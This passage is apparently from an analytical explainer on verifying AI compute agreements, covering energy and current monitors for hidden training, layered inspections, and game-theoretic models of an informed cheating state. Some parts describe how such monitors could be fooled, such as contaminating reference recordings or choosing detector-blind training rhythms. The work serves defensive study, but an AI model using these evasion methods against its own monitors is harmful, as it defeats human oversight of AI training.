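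An inspector could instead assume that a host training an advanced model would need 16-bit numbers for the hidden work too. This assumption removes the speed advantage and raises the energy needed per hidden operation, lowering 1.16 to 0.66 and 0.34 to 0.23. At the bottom of the table, most of the remaining room for hidden work comes from the overhead, and a trustworthy direct measurement of the overhead would cut 0.059 to 0.030.

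If these single-chip figures carried over unchanged to a data center with 10,000 chips, a β of 0.34 would leave room for hidden work equal to the output of 3,400 chips, and a β of 0.059 would leave room for the output of 590. Under the limit of 1,000 chips per subgoal discussed earlier, the meter would be adequate only with the assumptions about hidden work in place.

The formula and measurements are public, so an inspector can know about the ambiguity and plan around a β of 1.16. The host's knowledge advantage is that it knows where its own chips fall within the ranges: their voltage, the data they process, the state of their cooling and which useful work draws the least power. It can also run calibration tests on its own hardware whenever it likes.

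### Limits of the study

All the measurements come from one type of chip in one computing cluster. Energy use on three further A100s agreed to within 2 or 3%, but newer chips could have wider or narrower ranges. The platform did not let the team set the clock speed, so they did not measure the effect of voltage, which they estimate at a factor of about 1.5. A host that can vary the voltage could have more leeway than a factor of 1.16.

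In the model, the inspector also has a perfect meter. In the experiments, the team read energy from a counter inside the chip, which is fine in a laboratory, but an inspector could not trust that counter at a host's site. A meter on the supply cable would have its own errors and would also register power conversion and cooling, both of which would increase β. In a full data center, the host could choose how to spread declared work over thousands of chips. Kimpson and colleagues leave open how to calculate β in that case.

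The most important assumption is that the declared work really ran. A host that declared work at 42% of capacity and ran none of it could use that work's whole energy allowance, and all of its chip time, for something else. The same reasoning would then allow a β of 2 instead of 1.16. A power meter alone cannot detect this, so the inspector needs another check on subgoal 1.A.

### Room to hide and the chance of discovery

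A β of 0.34 means that a host could hide up to 0.34 of its capacity if it managed its energy perfectly. It does not mean that a cheater escapes 34% of the time or that the meter catches 66% of violations. A clumsy host might set off the alarm while hiding far less, for example by letting its declared work and its overhead both run at the top of their ranges. The size of the violation also matters, since a meter with a β of 0.34 cannot rule out a forbidden project that needs 0.3 of capacity, while one with a β of 0.23 can.

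The same three researchers do estimate detection probabilities for a different question, whether a data center is training a model when it claims only to be running one. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses the fact that large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, which gives the site's power draw a rhythm. In their simulations, a detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of honest ones. The best disguise they found escaped detection in up to 73% of recordings, but only 13% of disguised runs went undetected for a whole day. In small-scale training, that disguise also took 93% more computing to get the same result.

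Some runs of disguised training went undetected through all 288 five-minute recordings in a day because every recording of a run shares the same rhythm, and at certain rhythms the detector caught the training in only 1 to 7% of recordings. If each recording had an independent 27% chance of detection, almost no run would go a day undetected. The daily detection rate of 87% is an average over runs whose rhythms the simulation drew at random. A host that knew which rhythms the detector rarely catches and could steer toward them would face a lower rate, although its model and hardware would limit the choice.

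Other researchers measure the electric current to a single chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, trained a classifier on labeled examples from an H200, a newer Nvidia chip. It distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five seconds of current measurements. An inspector who relies on such a classifier has to anticipate what violations will look like.

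*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) avoids that requirement with a check that is fitted only to the declared work and flags everything else. The study recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200. The check flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows of training, including training under five kinds of disguise that were new to it. During a separate day of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

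These results look much better than a β of 1.16 would suggest, but the two measure different things. The check compares rapid changes in the current with earlier recordings of permitted work on the same chip, while β uses only total energy. An alarm indicates that the chip did something undeclared, but not how much. The test also used only one model, which at 168 million parameters is tiny by current standards, and the disguises did not adapt to the check. The chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours and spent only about half an hour on declared inference. With so little data, the false-alarm rate during inference could be as high as six an hour.

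The check's main weakness is its reference recordings, because the inspector has to make them on the host's chip while the host decides what runs. Kimpson used one set of recordings to teach the check what declared work looks like and another to set the alarm threshold. When idle time was missing from both, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle, which any inspector would notice. When the teaching set covered only one kind of inference but the threshold set also included idle time, the check missed all 188 episodes and never raised an alarm on declared work.

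A host could cause the same kind of silent failure by training a model during the recordings. The threshold allowed for 5% of the reference windows to be unusual. Once training made up about 5% of them, the check missed every window of the hidden run that most resembled declared work. It still flagged over 99% of undisguised training, so an inspector who tested the monitor with an ordinary training run would have concluded that it worked, without knowing what the host had run during the recordings.

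## Where an informed cheater concentrates its effort

To contaminate a monitor's reference recordings, a host would need people and chip time, and would have to accept some risk of exposure. It could use the same resources to weaken a different layer. Suppose it knows every detection probability exactly but can weaken only one layer. Its choice would then depend on whether the layers guard alternative routes or the same route.

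### The same numbers, opposite targets

Suppose one layer detects violations with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.5, and the host can halve either figure. If the layers guard alternative routes, the weakest-link rule applies and the host works on the weaker layer, which lowers its chance of being detected from 0.5 to 0.25. Halving the 0.9 instead would lower that chance only to 0.45.

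If the layers, with detection probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, are stacked on one route, their combined detection probability is 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Halving the weaker layer's probability lowers this to 1 − 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.925, while halving the stronger one's lowers it to 1 − 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.725, so the host should target the layer that the inspector trusts most. Even removing the weaker layer would only lower combined detection to 0.9, which the host could also achieve by reducing the stronger layer from 0.9 to 0.8.

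The general rule follows from multiplying the miss probabilities. If M is the chance that a violation escapes every layer, then

ln M = ln(1 − p₁) + ln(1 − p₂) + … + ln(1 − pₙ).

Lowering layer i from pᵢ to qᵢ changes only one term and raises ln M by

ln[(1 − qᵢ) / (1 − pᵢ)].

The host puts its effort where it will most increase its chance of escape. Halving the stronger layer's 0.9 probability of detection multiplies that chance by 0.55 / 0.1 = 5.5, while halving the weaker layer's 0.5 multiplies it by only 1.5. Taking one percentage point off the stronger layer helps the host as much as taking five points off the weaker one.

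A layer may be strong because it is hard to tamper with, which limits the host's choice between the stronger and weaker layers. But the host gains so much more from defeating the stronger layer that it can remain the better target even when it is much harder to defeat. If failed attempts had no consequences, an attempt on the stronger layer with a one-in-eight chance of success would still be worth more than a guaranteed success against the weaker one.

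Azaiez and Bier (2004), in *Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems*, arrive at a similar order of attack for a different reason, which is that it saves the attacker money. Their attacker tries components one at a time, knows the costs and the odds, and stops once the outcome is settled. If one success is enough and all attempts cost the same, it starts with the most fragile component. If it must defeat every component, it starts with the most robust, to avoid wasting money on the easy ones. Suppose each attempt costs 10 units and succeeds with probability 0.1 against one layer and 0.5 against the other. The chance of defeating both is 0.05 in either order, but starting with the harder layer costs 11 units on average, while starting with the easier one costs 15.

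Azaiez and Bier recommend that a defender who wants to raise the cost of attacks protect the most robust components of a redundant system first, again assuming equal attack costs. In *Modeling defensive resource allocation in multilayered systems under probabilistic and strategic risks* (2025), which uses data on school shootings, the defender divides resources until a strategic attacker is indifferent between layers. Neither model is about inspections, but both give an inspector reason not to neglect the security of its best layer just because that layer already scores well.

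A real host can choose among several routes, each covered by its own stack of verification layers, and tampering can change which route is best. In the invented figures used earlier for four routes, the detection probability was 0.42 for a hidden data center and 0.68 for undeclared work in a known one. If the host could switch off the sensor layer on either route, only whistleblowers and intelligence would remain, each with a 0.2 chance of detection, and the total for both routes would fall to 0.36. The known data center is already built, so a host that could defeat the sensors would probably use it. An inspector who ranked the routes by their untampered figures would therefore watch the wrong one.

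### What knowing the flaws adds

So far the host could weaken any layer. Suppose instead that three stacked layers each detect a violation with probability 0.8 and each have an independent 0.25 chance of a hidden flaw. The host can disable one layer completely, but only if that layer has a flaw, and an attempt on a sound layer has no effect.

Without tampering, the combined detection probability is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992. Disabling one layer leaves two, which detect the violation with probability 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. A host that picks its target at random finds a flaw a quarter of the time, for an average of

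0.25 × 0.96 + 0.75 × 0.992 = 0.984.

A host that knows where the flaws are succeeds whenever at least one exists. The probability of that is 1 − 0.75³, or about 0.58, so the average falls to

0.58 × 0.96 + 0.42 × 0.992 ≈ 0.974.

Knowledge is therefore worth about one percentage point here. It more than doubles the host's chance of finding a usable target, but a usable target is worth only 3.2 points, because the two remaining layers still catch 96% of violations. The same layers and the same knowledge give a very different result if each layer guards its own route:

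| Host's choice of target | Three stacked layers | Three alternative routes |
|---|---|---|
| No tampering | 0.992 | 0.80 |
| Random | 0.984 | 0.60 |
| Informed | 0.974 | 0.34 |

When the verification layers guard alternative routes, the informed host needs a flaw in only one of them, and no other layer backs up the one it disables. Its knowledge gives it a 26-point advantage.

From the host's side, the chance of escaping all the stacked layers rises from 0.8% to about 2.7%. That is more than triple, but still poor odds for a state that fears the penalty. The result also depends heavily on the flaws being independent, since a common flaw could let the host disable several layers with the effort needed for one.

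### Costs, traces and accomplices

Tampering is worthwhile only if the host gains more from it than the effort is worth. If an undetected violation is again worth 100 units, halving the stronger layer in the 0.9 and 0.5 stack is worth 22.5 units to the host, and halving the weaker one is worth 2.5. Disabling a flawed layer in the stack of three is worth 3.2. Fear of a penalty would raise all these figures, but a well-built stack can still make tampering not worth the effort, even for a host that knows where to tamper.

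A cheater that puts all its effort into one route can also make that route easier to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) judges that a host would find it difficult to conceal a facility with the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips, although inspectors could not rule one out with full confidence.

Then there is the chance that tampering itself gives the host away. Call this chance d. Lowering a layer from p to q helps the host only if (1 − q)(1 − d) is greater than 1 − p, which means that

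d < 1 − (1 − p) / (1 − q).

The limit is 0.33 for the weaker layer in the two-layer stack and 0.82 for the stronger one, so a host might accept a serious risk of exposure to weaken the stronger layer. Tamper-evident devices and random inspections raise d, and an inspector benefits most from using them to make d highest on the strongest layer.

The need for staff also raises d. Baker and colleagues point out that getting around on-chip security would require people to find or design weaknesses, alter hardware or change a design during manufacturing, and any of them could reveal it. One of their interviewees, who had worked in chip manufacturing, said that approval rules and testing mean many people in the company would by default know about a change to an existing design. Whistleblower programs and interviews therefore help protect the technical layers, in addition to being layers themselves.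 The violation itself also needs staff. Baker and colleagues counted between 287 and 1,254 named contributors to each of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini, though they expect automation to shrink such teams.

How much protection do extra accomplices give? Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, models the yearly rate of exposure of a secret kept by N people as

1 − (1 − a)ᴺ,

where a is each person's yearly chance of exposing it, on purpose or by accident. He estimated a from three secrets that did come out: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, the Tuskegee syphilis experiment and a scandal over FBI forensics. The estimates run from about 4 in a million to 2.5 in 10,000. At the highest of these rates, 100 extra accomplices over two years add a risk of about 5%, and at the lowest less than 0.1%. Neither comes anywhere near the limits of 0.33 and 0.82.

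These rates are weak evidence for inspections. They come from three cases, all of which were exposed, and no program rewarded the people involved for talking to an inspector. If such a program raised the highest rate tenfold, the same 100 people would add a risk of about 35%. That would cancel the gain from halving the weaker layer, but the host would still benefit from halving the stronger one.

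### Larger budgets and the case for spreading

A host with more resources will often do better by attacking several layers. Suppose that in the stack with detection probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, each unit of effort halves one layer's current probability. The host spends the first unit on the stronger layer, which lowers its probability to 0.45. Halving that again would multiply the chance of escape by only 1.41, while halving the other layer's probability would multiply it by 1.5, so the host spends the second unit on the other layer. If the layers guarded alternative routes instead, the host would spend every unit on the same layer.

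| Units of effort | Alternative routes: target and result | Stacked layers: target and result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 1 | Weaker layer, 0.25 | Stronger layer, 0.73 |
| 2 | Weaker layer, 0.13 | Originally weaker layer, 0.59 |
| 3 | Weaker layer, 0.06 | Originally stronger layer, 0.42 |

More resources can also make knowledge less valuable. In the example with three possible flaws, a host that could attempt two layers would face a detection probability of 0.968 if it chose them at random and 0.949 if it knew the flaws. With enough resources to attempt all three, it would face 0.936 either way, because it wouldn't need to know where the flaws are. This holds only if failed attempts have no consequences. If every attempt on a sound layer exposed the host, an uninformed host could lower its detection probability only to 0.984, by gambling that all three layers had flaws. An informed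 host would avoid the sound layers and still face 0.936.

Economists and engineers have studied budgets like these in games between an attacker and a defender, and they disagree about spreading because they make different assumptions. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, survey games in which whoever commits more resources to a point wins it. In the version closest to alternative routes, the defender has to hold all n points and the attacker needs one. The attacker puts everything on a single point chosen at random, whatever its budget. The defender, with budget X against the attacker's Y, holds every point with probability

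X / (2nY) if X is less than nY, and 1 − nY / (2X) otherwise.

With four routes and equal budgets, the defender succeeds one time in eight. It needs four times the attacker's budget to succeed half the time. The attacker chooses a route at random because all routes are equally exposed, but a host that knew of a flaw on one route would have a reason to prefer that route.

Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, add redundancy by grouping the targets into networks, and give both sides a cost per unit of force instead of a fixed budget. The attacker again strikes at most one network, but if the defender can save that network by holding any one target in it, the attacker hits every target there. In an inspection, the host would pick one route and work on all of its layers. This differs from the advice to begin with the strongest layer because an unattacked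 target in their model always holds, whereas a layer with a detection probability of 0.5 misses half of all violations even if the host does nothing to it.

Kovenock and Roberson note that in Clark and Konrad (2007), the side with less force at a target can still win it, with a probability proportional to its share of the total. The attacker then spreads its effort over every target, even though it needs to win only one. Hausken (2007), in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, uses the same kind of contest and adds budgets. For a system that fails if any component fails, Hausken's solution has both sides spend the same share of their budgets on each component. When one component becomes more expensive to attack, an attacker without a binding budget shifts effort to the others. A host with several routes can do the same. In a redundant system, the defender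 has the advantage because it can shift effort between components.

Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, tested both kinds of contest in a laboratory. Attackers tended to concentrate on a single target even in the contest where theory predicted attacks on all of them. Kovenock and Roberson report that in a 2010 version of the experiment, attackers in that contest struck a single target almost 45% of the time and every target less than 30% of the time.

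The case for attacking many routes may not apply to inspections. In these games, an attacker that fails against one target loses only the effort it spent there. But a host state caught on any one route is exposed as a cheater, so trying three routes at once gives the inspector three chances to detect the cheating.

*Modeling a Multitarget Attacker–Defender Game with Budget Constraints* (2017) gives the clearest result on budgets. It models terrorism against targets that each have their own value. As the budget grows, the attacker concentrates less on the most valuable target and attacks more targets. A defender who expects an attack on only one target suffers higher expected losses. The attacker in this model has an extra reason to spread its effort, because every target it hits is worth something, whereas a host gains nothing from defeating a layer unless its violation also escapes the others.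 But an inspector can make the same mistake as the defender. In the two-layer stack, an inspector who plans for one unit of tampering would expect a detection probability of 0.73, but a host with two units would face 0.59.

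## Why averaged estimates can be too high

In most of the examples so far, the inspector knew how well each layer worked and misjudged only how the host would respond. A real inspector will usually have only an estimate for each layer, such as the 0.5 given earlier for a sensor whose true figure was either 0.8 or 0.2. The host may know which figure is correct.

Averaging over the uncertainty gives the right answer for one layer and one violation picked at random. It can give the wrong answer when an inspector puts the averages into a larger calculation as if they were true values. The inspector may then overlook that an informed host chooses its route, that it chooses whether to cheat at all, or that one hidden flaw may weaken several layers at once. Each of these errors can occur without the others.

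### Choosing a route

Let D₁ to Dₙ be the true detection probabilities on n alternative routes. The host sees their values before it acts. The inspector doesn't, so it treats them as random and uses the averages E[D₁] to E[Dₙ] as its estimates. If it applies the weakest-link rule to those estimates, it predicts a detection probability equal to the smallest average. But the host picks the smallest true value, so the inspector needs the average of the minimum, which can never be higher:

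E[min(D₁, …, Dₙ)] ≤ min(E[D₁], …, E[Dₙ]).

The smallest of the true values D₁, …, Dₙ is always at most D₁, so averaging both sides gives E[min(D₁, …, Dₙ)] ≤ E[D₁]. The same holds for every other route, so the average of the minimum cannot exceed the smallest of the routes' averages. This is true whether or not the routes are independent. The two quantities are equal only if a single route is the weakest, or tied for weakest, in every case that the inspector considers possible.

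*Myopic Policies for Non-Preemptive Scheduling of Jobs with Decaying Value* (2016) uses the same inequality in a proof about scheduling and derives it from Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of curved functions. *Regret Equals Covariance* (2026) treats the gap between the two sides of the inequality as the expected value of perfect information, which is the average gain to a decision-maker from learning the true values before choosing. In an inspection, the decision-maker is the host, and the gain is a lower chance of discovery.

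Suppose there are three routes, and each independently has a detection probability of 0.9 or 0.3 with equal chance. Every estimate is 0.6, so the inspector predicts 0.6 overall. An informed host faces 0.9 only if all three routes are strong, which happens one time in eight. Otherwise it finds a route at 0.3. Its average is

1/8 × 0.9 + 7/8 × 0.3 = 0.375.

With n routes, the average is 0.3 + 0.6 / 2ⁿ, which falls to about 0.309 with six routes. The inspector's prediction stays at 0.6 for any number of routes, because it is the minimum of a list in which every value is 0.6.

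In this example the host can never do better than 0.3. If the inspector knows so little that each detection probability could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood, there is no such floor. The smallest of n independent values exceeds x only if all of them do, which has probability (1 − x)ⁿ. The average of the minimum is the area under that curve:

E[min(D₁, …, Dₙ)] = ∫₀¹ (1 − x)ⁿ dx = 1 / (n + 1).

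| Number of routes | Informed host, each route at 0.9 or 0.3 (estimates all 0.6) | Informed host, each route anywhere from 0 to 1 (estimates all 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.309 | 0.14 |

The framework from Baker and colleagues has four subgoals, but they split some of these further. A false declaration may concern training, inference or non-AI work, and a hidden cluster may sit inside a known data center or stand alone. Counted this way, a host has seven routes, and the value in the last column of the table would be 0.125 instead of the 0.20 for four. The real drop would probably be smaller, because the same layers cover closely related routes and the detection probabilities for those routes will tend to rise and fall together.

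When the host can choose among alternative routes, a link between their weaknesses helps the inspector. If one type of sensor guards all three routes, so that the chance of detection is either 0.9 on all of them or 0.3 on all of them, the host gains nothing by choosing and the average is again 0.6. The inspector is worst off when exactly one of two routes is weak and the inspector knows this but not which one it is. The estimate for each route is still 0.6, but an informed host always takes the route with a 0.3 chance of detection.

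The inspector can also be wrong about where to look. Suppose it has studied one route thoroughly and knows that the detection probability there is 0.55, while another route's is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3. The other route's estimate averages 0.6, so the well-studied route appears weaker. An informed host will use the other route when its detection probability is 0.3, which is half the time, so the host's average chance of being detected is 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.425.

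A host also does not need complete information. In the example with three routes, a host that has investigated only one will use it if it is weak and otherwise try one of the others, for an average of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45. A host that has investigated two already reaches 0.375. Learning about the third route would not change its choice, because it will take that route anyway if the other two are strong.

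### Deciding whether to cheat

Learning about the third route would matter to a host that might decide not to cheat. Suppose that a violation gains the host G if it escapes detection and costs it L if the inspector finds it. Cheating pays if (1 − D) × G is greater than D × L, which means that

D < G / (G + L).

If the penalty is as large as the gain, the threshold is 0.5. An inspector who sees three estimates of 0.6 will predict full deterrence because no route seems worth the risk. But an informed host has a 7/8 chance of finding a route at 0.3, and it cheats if it finds one. It then escapes detection 70% of the time, so about 61% of all cases (7/8 × 0.7) end in an undetected violation. The inspector discovers a violation in another 26%, and the host complies in the remaining 12.5%.

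A host that has investigated only two routes and found both strong stays compliant, because its best guess for the third is 0.6. Investigating all three raises a host's probability of cheating from 3/4 to 7/8.

This error can also occur with a single route. If the route's detection probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, the inspector's estimate of 0.6 is correct on average and again suggests full deterrence. But the host cheats only in the half of cases where the true figure is 0.3, and 35% of all cases end in an undetected violation.

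The size of the error depends heavily on the penalty. For the three-route example:

| Penalty compared with the gain | Host cheats if detection is below | Undetected violations predicted from averages | Undetected violations by an informed host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times as large | 0.20 | 0% | 0% |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0% | 61% |
| Half as large | 0.67 | 40% | 61% |
| No penalty | 1.00 | 40% | 63% |

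Averaged estimates work best when the penalty is severe enough to deter a host even on the route where verification is weakest. Based on the estimates, any penalty above two thirds of the gain would deter a host. To deter one that knows the weakest route, the penalty must be at least two and a third times the gain, which is 3.5 times the estimated threshold.

Knowledge can also deter a host from cheating. With one route and a penalty half as large as the gain, an uninformed host would always cheat, because the average chance of detection, 0.6, is below the 0.67 needed to deter it. It would escape detection in 40% of cases. An informed host would comply whenever the route was strong, and would cheat and escape detection in only 35% of all cases. An inspector who counted only undetected violations would therefore prefer the informed host here, although the violations that did occur would be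 much harder to catch.

Selective cheating also changes what an inspector should conclude from finding nothing. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the host would cheat if it expected to gain, and an 80% chance that it never would. With three routes and a penalty equal to the gain, an inspector who trusts the averages is certain of compliance from the start. Against an informed host, the probability of an undetected violation is 0.2 × 0.6125 = 0.1225, and the probability of finding nothing is 0.9475. After a clean inspection, the inspector should therefore be about 87% confident of compliance, below the 90% they might want.

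### A flaw that several layers share

A flaw shared by several layers can mislead an inspector even if the host knows nothing about it. Suppose three layers are stacked on one route, and each has a 0.25 chance of having a hidden flaw. A layer detects a violation with probability 0.8 if it is sound and 0 if it is flawed. The estimated detection probability for each layer is then 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, so on average each misses 0.4 of violations.

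If the flaws are independent, the combined detection probability is 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. Averages give the correct answer here, and going through every combination of sound and flawed layers leads to the same figure. But suppose that all three layers depend on the same component, so that either all of them have the flaw or none does. A quarter of the time nothing works. The rest of the time, the three sound layers miss 0.2³ = 0.008 of violations. The chance of escape is

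0.25 + 0.75 × 0.008 = 0.256,

and the detection probability is 0.744. A violation is four times as likely to escape as the averages imply. The inspector could not discover this by testing the layers one at a time, because each would still have an average detection probability of 0.6.

For two layers with miss probabilities M₁ and M₂, the general formula is

E[M₁M₂] = E[M₁] × E[M₂] + Cov(M₁, M₂).

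The covariance, the last term, is positive when the layers tend to be weak at the same time. Multiplying the averages leaves it out.

According to *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), reliability engineers have treated common causes as a dominant reason that redundant systems fail since the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The paper calculates upper and lower bounds on failure rates instead of a single figure. An inspector who couldn't tell whether flaws were common or independent might likewise report a range for the probability of detection, from 0.744 to 0.936. Even a 10% chance that the flaws are common raises the probability of escape from 0.064 to 0.083, an increase of 30%.

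Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, work through a similar problem. One of them had been involved in assessing Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant where a computer system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired system can each shut down the reactor. They suggest that assessors set aside a probability C for faults common to both channels, assume that the whole system fails if there is such a fault, and multiply only within the remaining 1 − C. The chance of failure is then at most

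C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A is the chance that the complex channel fails and P_B is the chance that the simple one has any fault at all. The calculation for three layers above has the same form, with C = 0.25 and three misses of 0.2 in place of the two channels.

Littlewood and Rushby consider a C of 1 in 100,000 plausible and conservative for a two-channel safety system that engineers have analyzed and tested at length. Nobody has tested AI verification layers nearly as thoroughly, so an inspector would have trouble defending such a small figure. Adding more layers with the same flaw cannot bring the chance of escape below C, so with a C of 0.25, ten layers would be hardly better than three.

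Some of the six layers described by Baker and colleagues could share flaws. Network taps and analog sensors may send their data to the same trusted computers for analysis, so a weakness in those computers could affect both layers. Whistleblower programs, interviews and human intelligence all depend on someone in the project being willing to talk or unable to lie well, so all three become weaker if a violation needs only a small, loyal team.

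Layers may also fail together without any shared flaw, because some violations are hard for all of them to detect. Littlewood and Rushby cite experiments in which separately developed programs did not fail independently. If one program fails on an input, that input is more likely to be difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail too. Suppose two layers each detect 90% of easy violations and 30% of hard ones, and half of all violations are hard. Each layer detects 60% of violations on average, so treating the layers as independent gives a combined detection rate of 84%. The correct rate for a random violation is 75%, because the pair detects 99% of easy violations and 51% of hard ones. A host that knows which violations are hard will choose one of those and face a 51% chance of detection.

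The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warns of another connection, which comes from the data behind the estimates. Analysts often estimate the reliability of similar components from the same records, so if the records make one component look better than it is, they do the same for the others. In the NRC's example, a system fails if two valves of the same type both fail to open. The average failure probability for such a valve is 0.0015, and squaring it gives about 2.3 in a million. But the analysts are unsure of the true probability, and averaging the square over its possible values gives 6 in a million, 2.7 times as high.

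An inspector with three identical sensors on one route would face the same problem. Suppose the sensors share a detection probability that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each sensor's average is 0.5, and using that average for all three gives a 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875 chance that at least one detects. The correct average is 0.75, because a low value for one sensor means a low value for all three. The estimate is too high even if the sensors never break down at the same time. The NRC therefore tells analysts to account for shared data and for common physical failures separately.

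It also warns that analysts who leave out shared data may discard scenarios that look too improbable to matter. An inspector who ignored every route with less than a 10% chance of escape could make a similar mistake if the layers shared a flaw, dismissing a route estimated at 6.4% when the true figure was 25.6%.

A flaw shared by all layers is even more dangerous if the host knows about it and cheats only when it exists. In the example with three layers and a threshold of 0.5, even the correct average of 0.744 is above the threshold, so the host appears fully deterred. But the flaw exists in 25% of cases, and an informed host cheats undetected in all of them. If the flaws were independent, the host could be sure of cheating undetected only when all three layers were flawed at once, which happens in 1 of 64 cases. With one or two flaws, the remaining layers would still detect at least 80%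 of violations, which is enough to deter the host.

### Calibrated estimates can still mislead

An inspector can be right about each layer's average detection rate and still overestimate its chance of catching a state that knows the weak routes. A set of estimates is calibrated if events with an estimated probability of 60% happen 60% of the time. Suppose an inspector assigns a detection probability of 0.6 to each of 1,000 routes, but the true probability is 0.9 for 500 of them and 0.3 for the other 500. If it staged one test violation on every route, it would catch about 450 on the strong routes and 150 on the weak ones, for a total of 600, so its estimates would be calibrated. But if real cheaters knew which routes were weak and used only those, the inspector would catch about 30% of them.

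Another inspector might correctly assign 0.9 or 0.3 to each route. Its estimates would also be calibrated, and it could predict what an informed host would do. The first inspector cannot tell strong routes from weak ones. Subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate would not help it do so, and the right amount would depend on how much the host knows, which is disputed in published work.

### When averages do no harm

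For layers stacked on one route, with independent detection probabilities D₁ to Dₙ, the average of a product equals the product of the averages:

E[1 − (1 − D₁) … (1 − Dₙ)] = 1 − (1 − E[D₁]) … (1 − E[Dₙ]).

An inspector can then use its per-layer estimates unchanged if the host has no other route and its decision to cheat doesn't depend on the flaws. Under those conditions, the host can't act on its knowledge of the flaws, however detailed. If the host can also tamper with the layers, the estimates can be used unchanged only if it can't use that knowledge to pick its target. The informed host in the earlier example with three flawed layers could do so.

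Independence is a demanding condition because it requires that the layers share no components or suppliers that could carry the same flaw, that no violation is hard for all of them to detect, and that the estimates come from separate evidence. The NRC describes separate data for every component as an ideal that analysts generally don't achieve. Dependence doesn't always hurt the inspector, though. If exactly one of the three layers had a flaw 75% of the time and none did otherwise, each would still detect 0.6 of violations on average, but together they would detect 0.968 instead of 0.936.

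The average is also correct for a host with several routes, as long as the same one is the weakest in every case the inspector considers possible. For example, if one route has a detection probability of 0.2 or 0.4 and all the others are above 0.5, the average of 0.3 is correct. But choosing the date, size or method of a violation can have the same effect as choosing a route. Suppose a host has only one route, whose detection probability is independently 0.9 or 0.3 each month, and it knows each month's figure in advance. If it can start its violation in any of the next six months, its average chance of detection is 0.309, the same as with six routes.

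A state's decision to cheat might not depend on the flaws, either because the government made it for political reasons or because the officials who decide never hear what their technicians have noticed. Averaged estimates also aren't too high for this reason if the gain is so large that the state would cheat at any of the possible detection probabilities, or the penalty so severe that it would cheat at none of them.

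## Estimating risk from an adversary that does its own research

To correct its averaged estimates, an inspector has to judge how much the host knows, usually without good evidence. Analysts of terrorism risk faced the same problem after the US Department of Homeland Security produced its first national assessment of bioterrorism in 2006. The department had used probabilistic risk analysis, which engineers developed for nuclear power plants. It asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government, for a review. In 2008 the council's committee recommended treating terrorists as intelligent adversaries who observe American defenses and choose whatever best serves their aims.

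### The case for estimating attack probabilities

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the department's approach. A common form of it is

Risk = P(A) × P(S | A) × C.

Expected harm, for example in deaths, is P(A) × P(S | A) × C, where P(A) is the probability of an attack, P(S | A) is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and C is the harm from a successful attack.

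Ezell and colleagues accepted that P(A) is the hardest of these to estimate, but pointed out that governments already act on such judgments and express them less clearly. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials behind it, meant odds of 65 to 35 in favor. State Department readers took the phrase to mean much lower odds, and the officials who wrote the estimate had themselves meant anything from 20% to 80%.

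They also knew that terrorists adapt, so they proposed estimating the probabilities under current defenses and revising them whenever the defenses change. Since analysts can hardly tell whether terrorists have noticed a change, they suggested showing decision-makers both the original and revised figures. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the estimator knows, and saw "no fundamental difference" in this respect between terrorists and natural or engineered systems.

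Brown and Cox (2011) rejected that comparison in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Brown had served on the committee that reviewed the department's assessment. Unlike an earthquake, an attacker can investigate its options and act on what it finds, whatever the defender believed beforehand.

A risk estimate can become wrong because the adversary learns it. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them and the bottom two because they probably won't work. That leaves only the third. An inspector that published its estimates for each verification layer would run a similar risk.

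### Testing a plan before using it

In Brown and Cox's main example, both sides initially believe that plan A has a 0.3 chance of success and plan B a 0.6 chance. The attacker can carry out only one plan and chooses the one more likely to work. A successful attack on an unprotected target kills 1 million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts deaths at either to 200,000.

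If the attacker learns nothing more, it chooses B, and the defender should protect only B. But suppose the attacker can first test B and find out for certain whether it would work. With probability 0.6 it would, and the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker falls back on A, which still has a 0.3 chance. Compared with no protection, protecting only B saves an expected

0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives,

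while splitting the protection saves

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 lives.

The defender's estimates of 0.3 and 0.6 were correct, but it made the worse choice because it gave no weight to a plan that the attacker would use 40% of the time.

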